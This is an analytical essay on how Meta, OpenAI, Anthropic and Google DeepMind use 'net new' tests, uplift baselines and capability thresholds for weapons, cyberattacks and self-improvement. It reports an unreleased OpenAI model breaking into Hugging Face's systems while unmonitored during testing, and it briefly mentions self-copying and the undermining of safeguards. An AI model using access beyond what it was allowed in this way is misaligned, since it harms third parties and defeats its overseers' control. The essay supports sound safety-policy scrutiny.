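# The "net new" test in AI risk thresholds: judging AI help with attacks that some people can already carry out

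## What the "net new" rule says and where it applies

Some AI developers use the "net new" test to decide which dangers their safety policies cover. Under the test, a policy covers a danger only if people without advanced AI could not already cause it at that scale, with that level of skill or for that money. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the rule in February 2025, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted its own version two months later. An attack that was impossible before AI clearly passes. The test is harder to apply when AI makes a known attack cheaper, faster or possible for people who lacked the training, and many of the dangers on the two companies' lists are of this kind.

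### The basic terms

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out the AI capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, covers the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections. The developer tests each model and compares the results with these descriptions.

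A threshold is usually based on a threat scenario, which describes how a given kind of actor could use a model to cause a catastrophe. In one of Meta's scenarios from 2025, an AI system carries out an entire break-in to a well-protected corporate network, to hold the company to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets. The break-in costs much less than criminals charge for the same service.

A claim that a model helps someone needs a baseline for comparison. The baseline is the set of tools, information and AI models that the assessor assumes the actor has without the model under test. Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what the actor achieves with the model and what the same actor would achieve with the baseline alone. The same navigation app, for example, can provide different amounts of uplift depending on the user and the baseline. A taxi driver who knows the city crosses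 it in 20 minutes with or without the app, so the uplift is zero. A newcomer needs 50 minutes without the app and 22 with it, an uplift of 28 minutes. If the newcomer already has a printed map, the trip takes 30 minutes without the app, and the uplift falls to eight minutes.

### The criteria for covering a danger

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) lists four criteria and covers only risks that meet all four. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's criteria partly informed them.

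The first criterion on both companies' lists is "plausible", which means that someone must be able to trace a causal path from the AI to the harm. Meta adds that testers must be able to simulate at least one threat scenario along that path. OpenAI has a separate criterion for testing, "measurable", which a capability meets if the company can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. The harm must also be very large. Meta calls it "catastrophic" and OpenAI calls it "severe", which OpenAI defines with figures for deaths and economic damage. The last criterion on both lists is "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible measure could prevent it after the outcome has occurred.

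The phrase "net new" comes just before that. Meta's original sentence covers an outcome that "cannot currently be realized as described" with "existing tools and resources", and it lists scale, threat actor and cost in brackets after "described". OpenAI and then Meta made small changes to this sentence, some of which matter. Meta made its changes in 2026, when it replaced its first framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

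| | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the bracket on scale, actor and cost opens | "i.e." | "including" | "e.g." |
| What the actor already has | "existing tools and resources" | the same, "e.g., available as of 2021" | "existing tools and resources" |
| What the actor lacks | nothing stated | "access to frontier AI" | "access to general-purpose AI" |

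The rule is about outcomes rather than capabilities such as skill at writing malicious code, which a model can have without anything new happening in the world. The word "cannot" seems to make the test yes-or-no, since an outcome that somebody could reach with great difficulty is still reachable. The bracketed text makes the test much less absolute, because greater difficulty usually means a higher cost or a more expert actor.

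"As described" ties the verdict to a piece of writing. "A cyberattack that costs a company money" fails the test, because criminals manage that without AI. Add to the description that the attacker is a single person on a small budget, and the same attack may pass. (If any saving may go into the description, it can seem that any saving at all is net new.)

An assessor compares the three features in the bracket, and a shortfall in any one of them is enough for an outcome to count as net new. An outcome that an actor can reach only at ten times the stated cost, for example, is not the outcome "as described". Meta's 2026 list has an example of each feature. Fraudsters have long befriended victims online to rob them, but the listed outcome is an automated version at a scale that causes large casualties or losses. Some chemical and biological weapons are already known, and Meta lists their spread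 to people of low or moderate skill. Expert teams already find serious flaws in popular software, given a month or more, while in the listed scenario an AI system finds and exploits such flaws for significantly less money or time.

The bracketed list leaves out time. Read strictly, Meta's original "i.e." makes scale, actor and cost the complete list, so a faster attack would count only if the speed also made it cheaper. But Meta's automated break-in scenario, in the same document, refers to an attack "in short amount of time". OpenAI's "including" and Meta's later "e.g." leave the list open, which fits the scenarios better.

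The words "currently" and "existing tools" define what the actor already has to work with. This includes search engines, textbooks and also hired help, since Meta compares its break-in scenario with black-market prices. Under Meta's first wording, it could also include AI models. A danger introduced by one year's models would then no longer be net new when the company assessed the next year's. OpenAI closed this gap by excluding frontier AI (the most advanced models of the day) and by giving 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as an example of a baseline date for existing tools. Meta's second framework excludes all general-purpose AI but gives no date. A specialised program for a single scientific task would apparently still count there as an existing tool.

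### Covering a danger and rating a model

A developer with a safety framework makes two decisions that are easy to confuse. It uses the "net new" rule to decide which dangers the framework covers, a decision it makes when writing the framework and revisits from time to time. It uses thresholds to decide how dangerous each new model is.

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if it meets the five criteria. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates each model in each category. A model reaches the High threshold if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if its capabilities present "a qualitatively new threat vector" without ready precedent, and OpenAI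 must then have safeguards in place even during development.

The "net new" test should not be carried over into this second decision, because High is meant to cover models that only strengthen a known line of attack. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". The biological and chemical category shows how the two decisions fit together. Its High threshold concerns "known" threats, and the change lies in who can make them. To meet it, a model must give a novice, by which OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create such a threat.

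The ratings of November 2026 show the effect of the second decision when the first is held constant. OpenAI released two models together, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to the company assessment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Self-improvement was on the list of dangers for both models, but only Astra reached the High threshold.

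Meta's first framework separated the two decisions less sharply. It gave its top rating, critical, to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that nobody could carry out the scenario without the model. This is close to the "net new" test applied to one model at a time. Meta rated a model high if it gave "significant uplift" short of that, and moderate if it gave no significant uplift. Meta would stop developing a model rated critical and would not release one rated high.

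Meta's second framework rates a model high if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. This test is weaker, since a model that helps a lot can meet it even if the scenario was already possible. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two routes to the critical rating, and the other is a substantial contribution that arises during continued development. Meta therefore relaxed the test for rating a model but left the test for covering a danger almost unchanged. A checker who reads that some risk "was not net new" needs to know which decision the developer was defending. The rule allows a developer to leave a danger off the list for that reason, but OpenAI's text doesn't support using it to justify a low rating, because the rating depends on how much the model helps.

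OpenAI keeps a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not meet its criteria for tracking. The list includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, the undermining of safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological threats. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked a broader category called Model Autonomy, which was split up in 2025. OpenAI kept tracking self-improvement, because it considered this a distinct "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", and moved self-copying and long-range autonomy to the Research Categories. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet its four criteria, for instance because they develop gradually, and leaves those to its other safety processes.

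### Why developers wanted the rule, and an early objection

Almost any capable model can provide information that could help someone do harm, such as explanations of chemistry or computer code, but so can a library. If a developer restricted every such model, it would be restricting models for information that a search engine already provides, which would hinder students and researchers and do little for safety. Meta made a similar argument in 2025, writing that starting from outcomes would let it avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone" and "unduly hindering innovation". It also wanted to concentrate on a few urgent dangers instead of many theoretical ones. Meta stood to benefit from this approach, since it planned to keep releasing models openly and a rule that discounts existing dangers makes release easier to justify. The argument still holds,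 because the only way to tell whether a model has added anything is to compare it with what people can already do.

The rule has a drawback, which OpenAI mentions in a footnote. Past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but they provide the least evidence about net new ones, and a company may need heavy safeguards against a harm that has never occurred.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), objected to the list of criteria as a whole. As he read it, the framework now applied only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". OpenAI had dropped the first version's category for unknown unknowns, dangers that nobody had yet identified. As he understood the new approach, the company would revise the framework once such a danger became known. He thought this defeated the purpose, because a developer needs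 to track risks long before they become problems.

Mowshowitz's main example was persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework and did not list it even among the Research Categories. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. It would handle its own part through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that would exclude persuasion, "instantaneous or irremediable". He granted that this criterion makes some sense, since a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it starts, but a very persuasive AI might talk them out of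 doing so.

Most of this objection applies to the "plausible", "measurable" and "instantaneous or irremediable" criteria. It applies less directly to "net new", because an outcome has to be described before anyone can compare it with what was possible in 2021, so the test can't be applied to a danger nobody has described. The Research Categories answer part of the objection, but only for dangers that OpenAI has at least named.

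Events in 2026 lent Mowshowitz some support. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. But cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category. Pachocki described a mistake in judging one model, which a longer list of dangers might not have prevented.

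### The status of OpenAI's rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the reason was that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds imagined in a document that mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI also announced changes to its safety practices, covering monitoring, security and earlier safeguards during development, but these did not address which dangers the framework should cover.

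OpenAI had published no new version of its framework by early December 2026 and was still using the one from April 2025. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis. At the end of that month, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) to cover training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November, is still organised by Tracked Categories and by High and Critical thresholds.

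OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in use since May 2026, is separate from the rewrite. It explains how the company's practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a danger that fails the "net new" test in one document may still count under the other.

The April 2025 wording therefore applies to OpenAI's models for now, and it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep "net new" in the rewrite. Meta kept the term when it rewrote its own framework.

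## Why the answer depends on how the outcome is described

Neither Meta nor OpenAI has specified how detailed the description of an outcome should be. That choice alone can determine whether the outcome is net new.

### An objection to Meta's ratings

Meta's first frontier AI framework rated a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and high if it gave significant uplift short of that. A commenter on *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post about it on the discussion site LessWrong, raised the problem. The commenter welcomed the framework but suspected that the two ratings were "a distinction without a difference".

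The commenter pointed to the 2001 anthrax attacks, which show that biological weapons are already possible. A model that makes part of the work cheaper or quicker does not create that possibility, but it does make an attack possible on a smaller budget or by an earlier deadline than before. An attack within those limits depends on the model, so the model "uniquely enables" it. Meta would therefore have to rate any model that helps with a known threat as critical, never as high.

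The difference mattered because only a critical rating could stop development. If the argument were taken literally, Meta would have to abandon a model because it saved a terrorist a few days. Meta is very unlikely to have wanted that, and the commenter ended by asking whether the logic held.

### The argument in exact terms

Suppose an assessor describes outcomes by actor, scale, cost and time. A case is one exact combination of the four, such as five trained people harming a thousand others after spending $1.0m and a year. Let W be the set of cases people can achieve without AI, and A the set they can achieve with it. Anyone who has an AI model can choose not to use it, so every case in W is also in A. The cases in A but not in W are the ones AI has made possible.

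Most descriptions of an outcome cover many cases. For example, "the attack for at most $2m" covers every version that costs $2m or less, whoever carries it out. People can bring about the outcome if they can achieve at least one of these cases. If D is the set of cases the description covers, the outcome is net new when D shares at least one case with A and none with W.

Now take an invented attack that costs at least $1.0m without AI and at least $0.9m with it, and hold everything else constant.

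| Description | Possible without AI? | Possible with AI? | Net new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack for at most $0.85m | No | No | No |
| The attack for at most $0.95m | No | Yes | Yes |
| The attack for at most $1.2m | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone carries out the attack | Yes | Yes | No |

If the lowest cost of an attack is C₀ without AI and C₁ with it, carrying out the attack on a budget of B is net new exactly when B is at least C₁ and less than C₀. Such a budget exists whenever C₁ is smaller than C₀, even by a dollar. The same reasoning applies when the description specifies a deadline, a number of victims or a level of training. An assessor who is free to choose the description can therefore find a net new outcome for any model that helps at all, which makes the test trivial.

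The last row of the table has the opposite fault. "Someone carries out the attack" covers every actor and every budget, so a single case in W is enough to make this outcome fail the test. If AI cut the cost from $1.0m to $1,000, far more people could afford the attack, but the outcome would still not be net new. No fall in price could change the result for a known attack, so applying the test to known attacks would be pointless.

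Useful descriptions lie somewhere between these two. If the outcome is described as "a small group carries out the attack for less than $0.5m", the result of the test depends on the facts, as it should. But whoever writes the description chooses the $0.5m figure. Two assessors could agree on every measurement and still reach different verdicts because one wrote $0.5m and the other $0.95m.

This explains why readers could have opposite worries about Meta's first framework. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a biological weapon that a small group of human experts could also design, or a scenario that another AI model would also enable. The Center concluded that Meta's thresholds were so narrow that fewer models would need safeguards, whereas on the commenter's reading nearly every helpful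 model would be critical. Meta's glossary allows both readings. It counts a model as critical if a specified scenario "would not occur without this particular model", and the experts' weapon is a different scenario only if the description specifies the attackers.

### How well the replies work

An obvious reply is that the assessor has to write the scenario before testing the model. An assessor who doesn't yet know that the model cuts the cost to $0.9m can't deliberately pick $0.95m to fall within the gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends a procedure of this kind in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It describes testing how far a model would help a malicious actor achieve "predefined threat scenarios" and setting graded levels according to how useful the model is.

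A model can be rated high under Meta's definition if the scenario is fixed in advance and includes a budget, so the commenter's conclusion doesn't follow in that case. Suppose the scenario is carrying out the invented attack for at most $0.5m. A model that lowers the cost from $1.0m to $0.9m gives little help and would be moderate. If it lowers the cost to $0.6m, it gives a lot of help but the scenario still isn't possible, which fits Meta's definition of high. If it lowers the cost to $0.45m, the scenario becomes possible and the model is critical.

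However, writing the scenario before any testing does not settle what the budget should be. Somebody could choose $0.95m in good faith, and the test would be just as trivial to meet. If they chose $10, no model would ever meet it.

The first version of Meta's framework also allowed the scenarios to change. If a model appeared to uniquely enable one, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and assess the model again. The model could then "move to the High threshold in the new iteration of the Framework". This is sensible in one respect, because an attacker who completes one part of a long plan has not yet caused a catastrophe. But Meta would have been rewriting the test after seeing the result, when it had the most to gain from a different result.

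A second solution is to count only significant savings. Meta already did this in its cyberattack scenarios, where the attack must cost "significantly less" than criminals charge for it, or take little time. On any ordinary reading, this rules out the $0.95m attack, because a budget 5% below the old price is not significantly lower. Excluding such a small saving also fits the purpose of the rule, since it would rarely change who can attack.

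It is hard to say how large a saving must be to count. In a footnote, Meta wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Instead, experts would assess whether uplift was significant, and senior decision-makers would approve the result. A fixed percentage would still require judgement, because a saving of $100,000 that means little to a government may be decisive for a person acting alone.

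Meta's first version also used "significant" in two ways. A significant saving was one of the conditions for completing a cyberattack scenario, which pointed to a critical rating, while "significant uplift" towards a scenario pointed to a high one. The commenter had a point about these scenarios, because without a figure for the saving, it is hard to tell a model that achieves a significant saving from one that only helps a lot towards it.

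Meta's own text contains a better answer, based on missing steps. Meta explained that each scenario described an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. If a model did not uniquely enable that part, Meta reasoned, the catastrophe remained out of reach because "this essential part is still a barrier". For example, if a group of untrained people can manage three steps of a four-step plan, a model that halves the time for those three gives significant uplift. The group still cannot complete the fourth step, so the model is rated high. A model that also gets them through the fourth step is rated critical. Because the difference between the ratings is whether the group can complete that step, no choice of budget turns one rating into the other.

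This works only for people who cannot already carry out the attack, and the commenter's example was people who can. An expert team that can already manage all four steps has no barrier left for the model to remove. Meta overlooked this case. A model may fail to uniquely enable a step because it is not capable enough, in which case the step is still a barrier, or because the attackers never needed its help, in which case there is no barrier.

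The Center for AI Policy had a different objection to the missing-step approach. Meta's first evaluations checked whether a model had all the capabilities that a scenario required, so the Center argued that a model that helped with only one important step would escape some of the safeguards. This fairly describes how a model would reach a critical rating, but the definition of high was wider and covered a model that significantly improved performance on key tasks.

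One could also reply that the commenter confused two decisions, because "net new" is used to choose which dangers to list, not to rate models. This would be a nearly complete defense of OpenAI's framework, which rates models by other tests. It helps the first version of Meta's framework much less, because "uniquely enable" also compares the world with the model to the world without it. Any dispute about how to describe the outcome therefore arises again when Meta rates a model.

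The reply does make the problem less serious when the developer is choosing which dangers to list. Too detailed a description adds a minor danger to the list and leads to some unnecessary tests, while too broad a description leaves out a serious danger that the developer may then never test for. This is a reason to prefer the more detailed description when choosing dangers, and to use the ratings to judge their size.

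None of these replies helps much when an actor can already carry out the attack and would now do so more cheaply. Meta's rating for that actor depended on a cost or deadline that someone had to choose.

### OpenAI's "existing risk vectors"

In OpenAI's framework, a danger must be net new to become a Tracked Category, yet the High threshold concerns "existing risk vectors", and only the Critical threshold requires a new risk vector with "no ready precedent".

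Most of the puzzle is resolved if "vector" means a route to harm and "outcome" also covers who takes that route and how much harm they do. An old route can then lead to a new outcome, such as novices creating known biological threats. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's concern at the High threshold is that automation will increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks", so the scale would be new.

This solution works only if the description of the outcome includes the actor or the scale, and OpenAI does not always include them. It describes the biological risk at the High threshold as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors using known threats. Non-state actors have carried out such attacks before, so more frequent attacks are a net new outcome only if the number of attacks counts as part of the scale. OpenAI doesn't say whether it does.

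AI self-improvement fits this solution less well. A model reaches the High threshold in this category if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In principle a rich company could hire those engineers, so the outcome is new only if its description includes the cost or the time. OpenAI calls High an "earlier milestone", by which it must have made significant progress on the safety work that Critical self-improvement will require. This suggests another reading, in which the category is on the list because of its worst outcome and the High threshold serves as an early warning.

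The LessWrong argument has little force against OpenAI's biological thresholds, because neither mentions cost. A model that helps novices create a known threat is High whether it saves them a tenth of the cost or nearly all of it. The main way for a model to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It can also reach Critical if, when connected to suitable equipment, it completes the whole production of a threat without human intervention. That threat may be one that governments already regulate, so a model can reach even the Critical threshold through a new way of producing an existing weapon.

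Describing an outcome without its price makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose a model helps experts, but no one else, make a known weapon at a tenth of the usual cost. The biological High threshold is about novices, and the Critical threshold is about new threats or full automation. Under OpenAI's general definition, the model would probably count as High because it significantly increases an existing risk, but the specific threshold does not clearly cover it. An assessor would have to decide whether the general definition or the specific threshold takes priority.

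OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model qualifies for that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal. When OpenAI announced the rating, it relied on these conditions and did not argue separately that the threat had no ready precedent.

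That argument would have run into the description problem. Skilled people have long broken into well-protected software through unknown flaws, so the outcome has many precedents if it is described broadly. It is new only if the description includes "without human intervention". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company tested this feature directly. Its experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to contribute knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of the work. Under these conditions, Astra broke into a widely used browser and gained full control of an operating system.

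Specific conditions avoid an argument about precedent, but their wording still needs interpretation. OpenAI describes both of its targets as hardened, meaning their makers had added strong protections. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw the model succeed against browsers, phones and cloud databases, but never against a fully hardened target. These results can both be true if OpenAI and Irregular used different standards for calling a target hardened. A checker would need to know OpenAI's standard and how many systems count as "many".

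In 2025, Mowshowitz worried that OpenAI might have set the High threshold for cybersecurity too high, and that models would pass quickly from High to Critical. The second worry proved justified. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and about seven months later it designated Astra as Critical. A developer that waits for an unprecedented outcome may have little time to prepare once a model has strengthened existing ones.

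### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta dates the second version of its framework to 7 April 2026. In the change log, Meta lists the switch from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to" but gives no reason for it.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives significant uplift but does not enable any scenario | Could substantially contribute to a scenario if deployed |
| What follows from high | No release | Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate |
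| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario | Could substantially contribute during continued development, or could uniquely enable a scenario if deployed |
| What follows from critical | Development stops | Development continues only with adequate safeguards |
| What a scenario describes | An essential part of the path to catastrophe | The path from end to end, as far as Meta can simulate it |

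The most important change for the LessWrong argument is that Meta has removed the condition on which the commenter's dilemma depended. In 2025 a model could be rated high only if it did "not enable execution of any threat scenario". Without that condition, nobody has to find a budget at which a known attack counts as new.

The new standard is also vague. Under Meta's definitions, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". Meta has dropped the sentence about a scenario that would not occur without this particular model. A material factor is clearly less than an essential one, but the definition leaves the difference unspecified. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating.

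The commenter's argument still applies to the one route to a critical rating that kept "uniquely enable". But that route also requires a risk that Meta cannot mitigate "in the proposed deployment context", a condition Meta kept from 2025. *Meta Frontier AI Framework* criticised this condition when it was new, arguing that Meta could avoid ever having to stop development by narrowing the proposed deployment. The rating can therefore depend on how the release is described, as well as on how the attack is described.

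The other way a model can be rated critical depends on when the danger arises. A model is high if it could substantially contribute to a scenario once Meta deploys it, and critical if it could do so while Meta is still developing it, for instance because somebody steals it or it acts on its own. This line is easier to draw than the old one because it does not depend on whether an attack was possible before. The choice between the two ratings also matters less, since Meta can now continue with a model at either rating if the safeguards are good enough.

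Meta has partly dealt with the description problem in its list of dangers by defining the outcome as making an attack easier or cheaper. In 2025, its first cybersecurity outcome was the automated break-in to a well-protected company. In 2026, it is something that "substantially lowers the barrier or reduces cost" of a highly damaging cyberattack, so the fact that such attacks already happen is no longer an objection. The matching scenario compares the attack's cost and time with what is feasible without frontier AI.

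This makes the size of the saving the main question, and it also makes the wording circular in places. In the same scenario, an AI system "substantially contributes" to a break-in, and Meta rates a model high if it could substantially contribute to the scenario. Read literally, this wording only requires the model to be a material factor in an event in which AI is a material factor. Meta presumably means a single large contribution.

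Meta also loosened the "net new" criterion when it replaced "i.e." with "e.g.". An outcome can be new in more ways when its description includes more features, so the criterion is now easier to meet and excludes fewer dangers. This does less harm when the criterion is used to draw up a list of dangers, because Meta can still rate a model moderate if the model contributes little to a listed danger. It would have been a serious fault if "net new" decided the ratings.

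## Writing the threat scenario: actor, scale, cost and time

Whether AI help counts as "net new" depends on how the threat scenario is described, so the scenario has to specify who attacks, how much harm they do, what they spend and how long they take. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each specify some of these, but none specifies all four for any kind of attack.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse both compare what people can do with a model to what they could do without recent AI. The result depends on which people the assessor has in mind, so these thresholds have the same problem as a "net new" test, although neither company phrases them that way.

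### The actor

In OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a similar threshold for weapons that are not novel. A model meets it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of a basic background.

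These two actors differ. A mathematics graduate who has never worked in a laboratory fits Anthropic's example but probably does not have a "relevant" background in OpenAI's sense. The difference matters when testers recruit participants, because biology graduates and mathematicians start from different levels and may gain different amounts from the same model.

The argument for choosing novices is that far more people hold a science degree than could build a weapon today, so a model that closed that gap would add many potential attackers. But "novice" describes only training. A novice with $5m can hire experts, and hired help is one of the resources that already exist. If the scenario doesn't specify a budget, an assessor can always argue that a rich enough novice could have managed without AI.

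Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that concerns "low to medium resourced actors" and does not mention their training. An unemployed virologist with $10,000 in savings is low-resourced, so a model that helped only that person could meet this threshold but would not meet OpenAI's, which concerns novices. A wealthy cult with no scientists would count as novices under OpenAI's threshold but might have too much money to be "medium resourced" under DeepMind's, although DeepMind does not define the upper limit.

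DeepMind gives a reason for its choice in a discussion of security. It expects these actors to gain the most from a model's help with such weapons and considers them unlikely to be able to steal the model. The choice of actor therefore also affects how closely DeepMind thinks developers should guard a model.

Meta describes both the skill and the resources of the actors in most of its 2026 weapons scenarios, which is the better design. The scenarios for known weapons of medium impact involve small cells of people with low or moderate skill, while those for known weapons of high impact involve well-resourced, highly skilled groups. Meta gives no figures for skill or resources, so two assessors could still disagree about how to classify a particular group.

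| Threshold or scenario | Training | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known weapons | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Not stated | Low to medium |
| Meta, known medium-impact weapons | Low or moderate skill | A small cell, no budget stated |
| Meta, known high-impact weapons | High skill | Well-resourced group |

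Thresholds for cyberattacks usually don't specify the attacker. DeepMind's requires enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" but leaves open who receives it. Meta's cyber scenarios and OpenAI's High threshold don't specify an attacker either, and Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. One possible reason is that an AI system can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, which makes the training of the person using it less important. But a threshold that covers every attacker also covers intelligence agencies, which can already do much of what these thresholds describe.

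OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. The middle one repeats most of the High threshold's wording but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". OpenAI doesn't say how small, but the phrase excludes states and lets an assessor ask what a group of modest size could do before it had the model's help.

The same document is relevant to a case that the Preparedness Framework leaves unclear, in which a model helps experts, but no one else, make a known weapon more cheaply. The document's lowest tier for weapons includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts". The wording is imprecise, and OpenAI may have meant only that the model lowers them slightly, but it suggests that OpenAI worries least about help for people who already have the skills.

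### Anthropic's new actor for novel weapons

Anthropic has a more demanding threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and has changed the actor it describes more than once. In March 2025, according to its list of policy updates, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026 the example was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Version 3.3 of the policy, effective 26 May 2026, changed the actor again, and version 3.4 keeps that wording.

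The current text describes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of the world's leading specialists to design a novel weapon and use it. Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of how many such specialists there are. A model meets the threshold if the team can use it in place of the specialist to both design and use the weapon.

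Anthropic set the old and new wording side by side in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8. The two versions differ in four ways.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
| What the model must do | Help significantly | Replace the specialist, from design to use |
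| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What the actor has without the model | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording extends the idea of a missing step to a missing specialist. The team has money, staff and equipment, and the assessor asks whether the model can do the specialist's work, which is all the team lacks. This test is more definite than asking whether help is "significant", because an assessor can compare the model's work with a specialist's. Anthropic also wanted the team to be one that real attackers could plausibly assemble.

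Anthropic may have based its threshold on a specialist whom attackers do not need. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), argued that the lack of a top virologist is one of many barriers that together protect people. He thought a well-funded state would have a chance of success with second-tier virologists. If he is right, a model could help such a state a great deal without meeting the threshold, because it would not be replacing a top virologist.

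Anthropic described the change in the system card as a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its past arguments for a model falling short of the old threshold would also show that the model falls short of the new one. This is a weak defence, because it would also be true if Anthropic had raised the threshold. The disputed cases are models that might have met the old threshold and do not meet the new one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique published on LessWrong, points out that a model's failure to meet the new wording does not show whether it would have met the old.

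Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to pass. It does require more help from the model, but it requires less harm. If a team used a model in place of a specialist and produced a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, the model would meet the new threshold but not the old one, which required far more damage. The stricter requirement on help probably matters more, because a model has to meet it no matter how harmful the weapon is.

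The new definition of the actor also excludes teams that already have the specialist they need. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it was uncertain how much its model might speed up such people. Under the current wording, faster work by a complete team doesn't count towards the threshold.

### The scale of harm

OpenAI has two numerical definitions of very large harm. Under its Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses much lower figures, covering the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

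If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, the two financial figures differ by a factor of at least 200. A cyberattack that costs $5 billion is well above the $1 billion figure but far below the higher one. The lower figures also exclude some attacks that the higher ones include. An attack that kills 20 people and gravely injures 3,000 is severe under the Preparedness Framework, but it reaches a figure in the governance framework only if it also causes $1 billion in losses.

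The words "single incident" are also ambiguous. A fraud ring might take $10,000 from each of 500,000 people, $5 billion in all. That is five times the limit if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes near it. Meta's scenario for automated scams avoids this question because it covers losses from scams carried out at scale, but Meta doesn't say how large the losses must be.

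Anthropic deliberately avoids such figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. For novel weapons, it refers to COVID-19. Readers have a rough sense of that scale, but the pandemic killed millions, closed schools, shut down industries and lasted for years, and a weapon might match only one of these effects. The threshold is also meant to cover chemical weapons, but these do not spread from person to person, so it is hard to see how one could do comparable damage.

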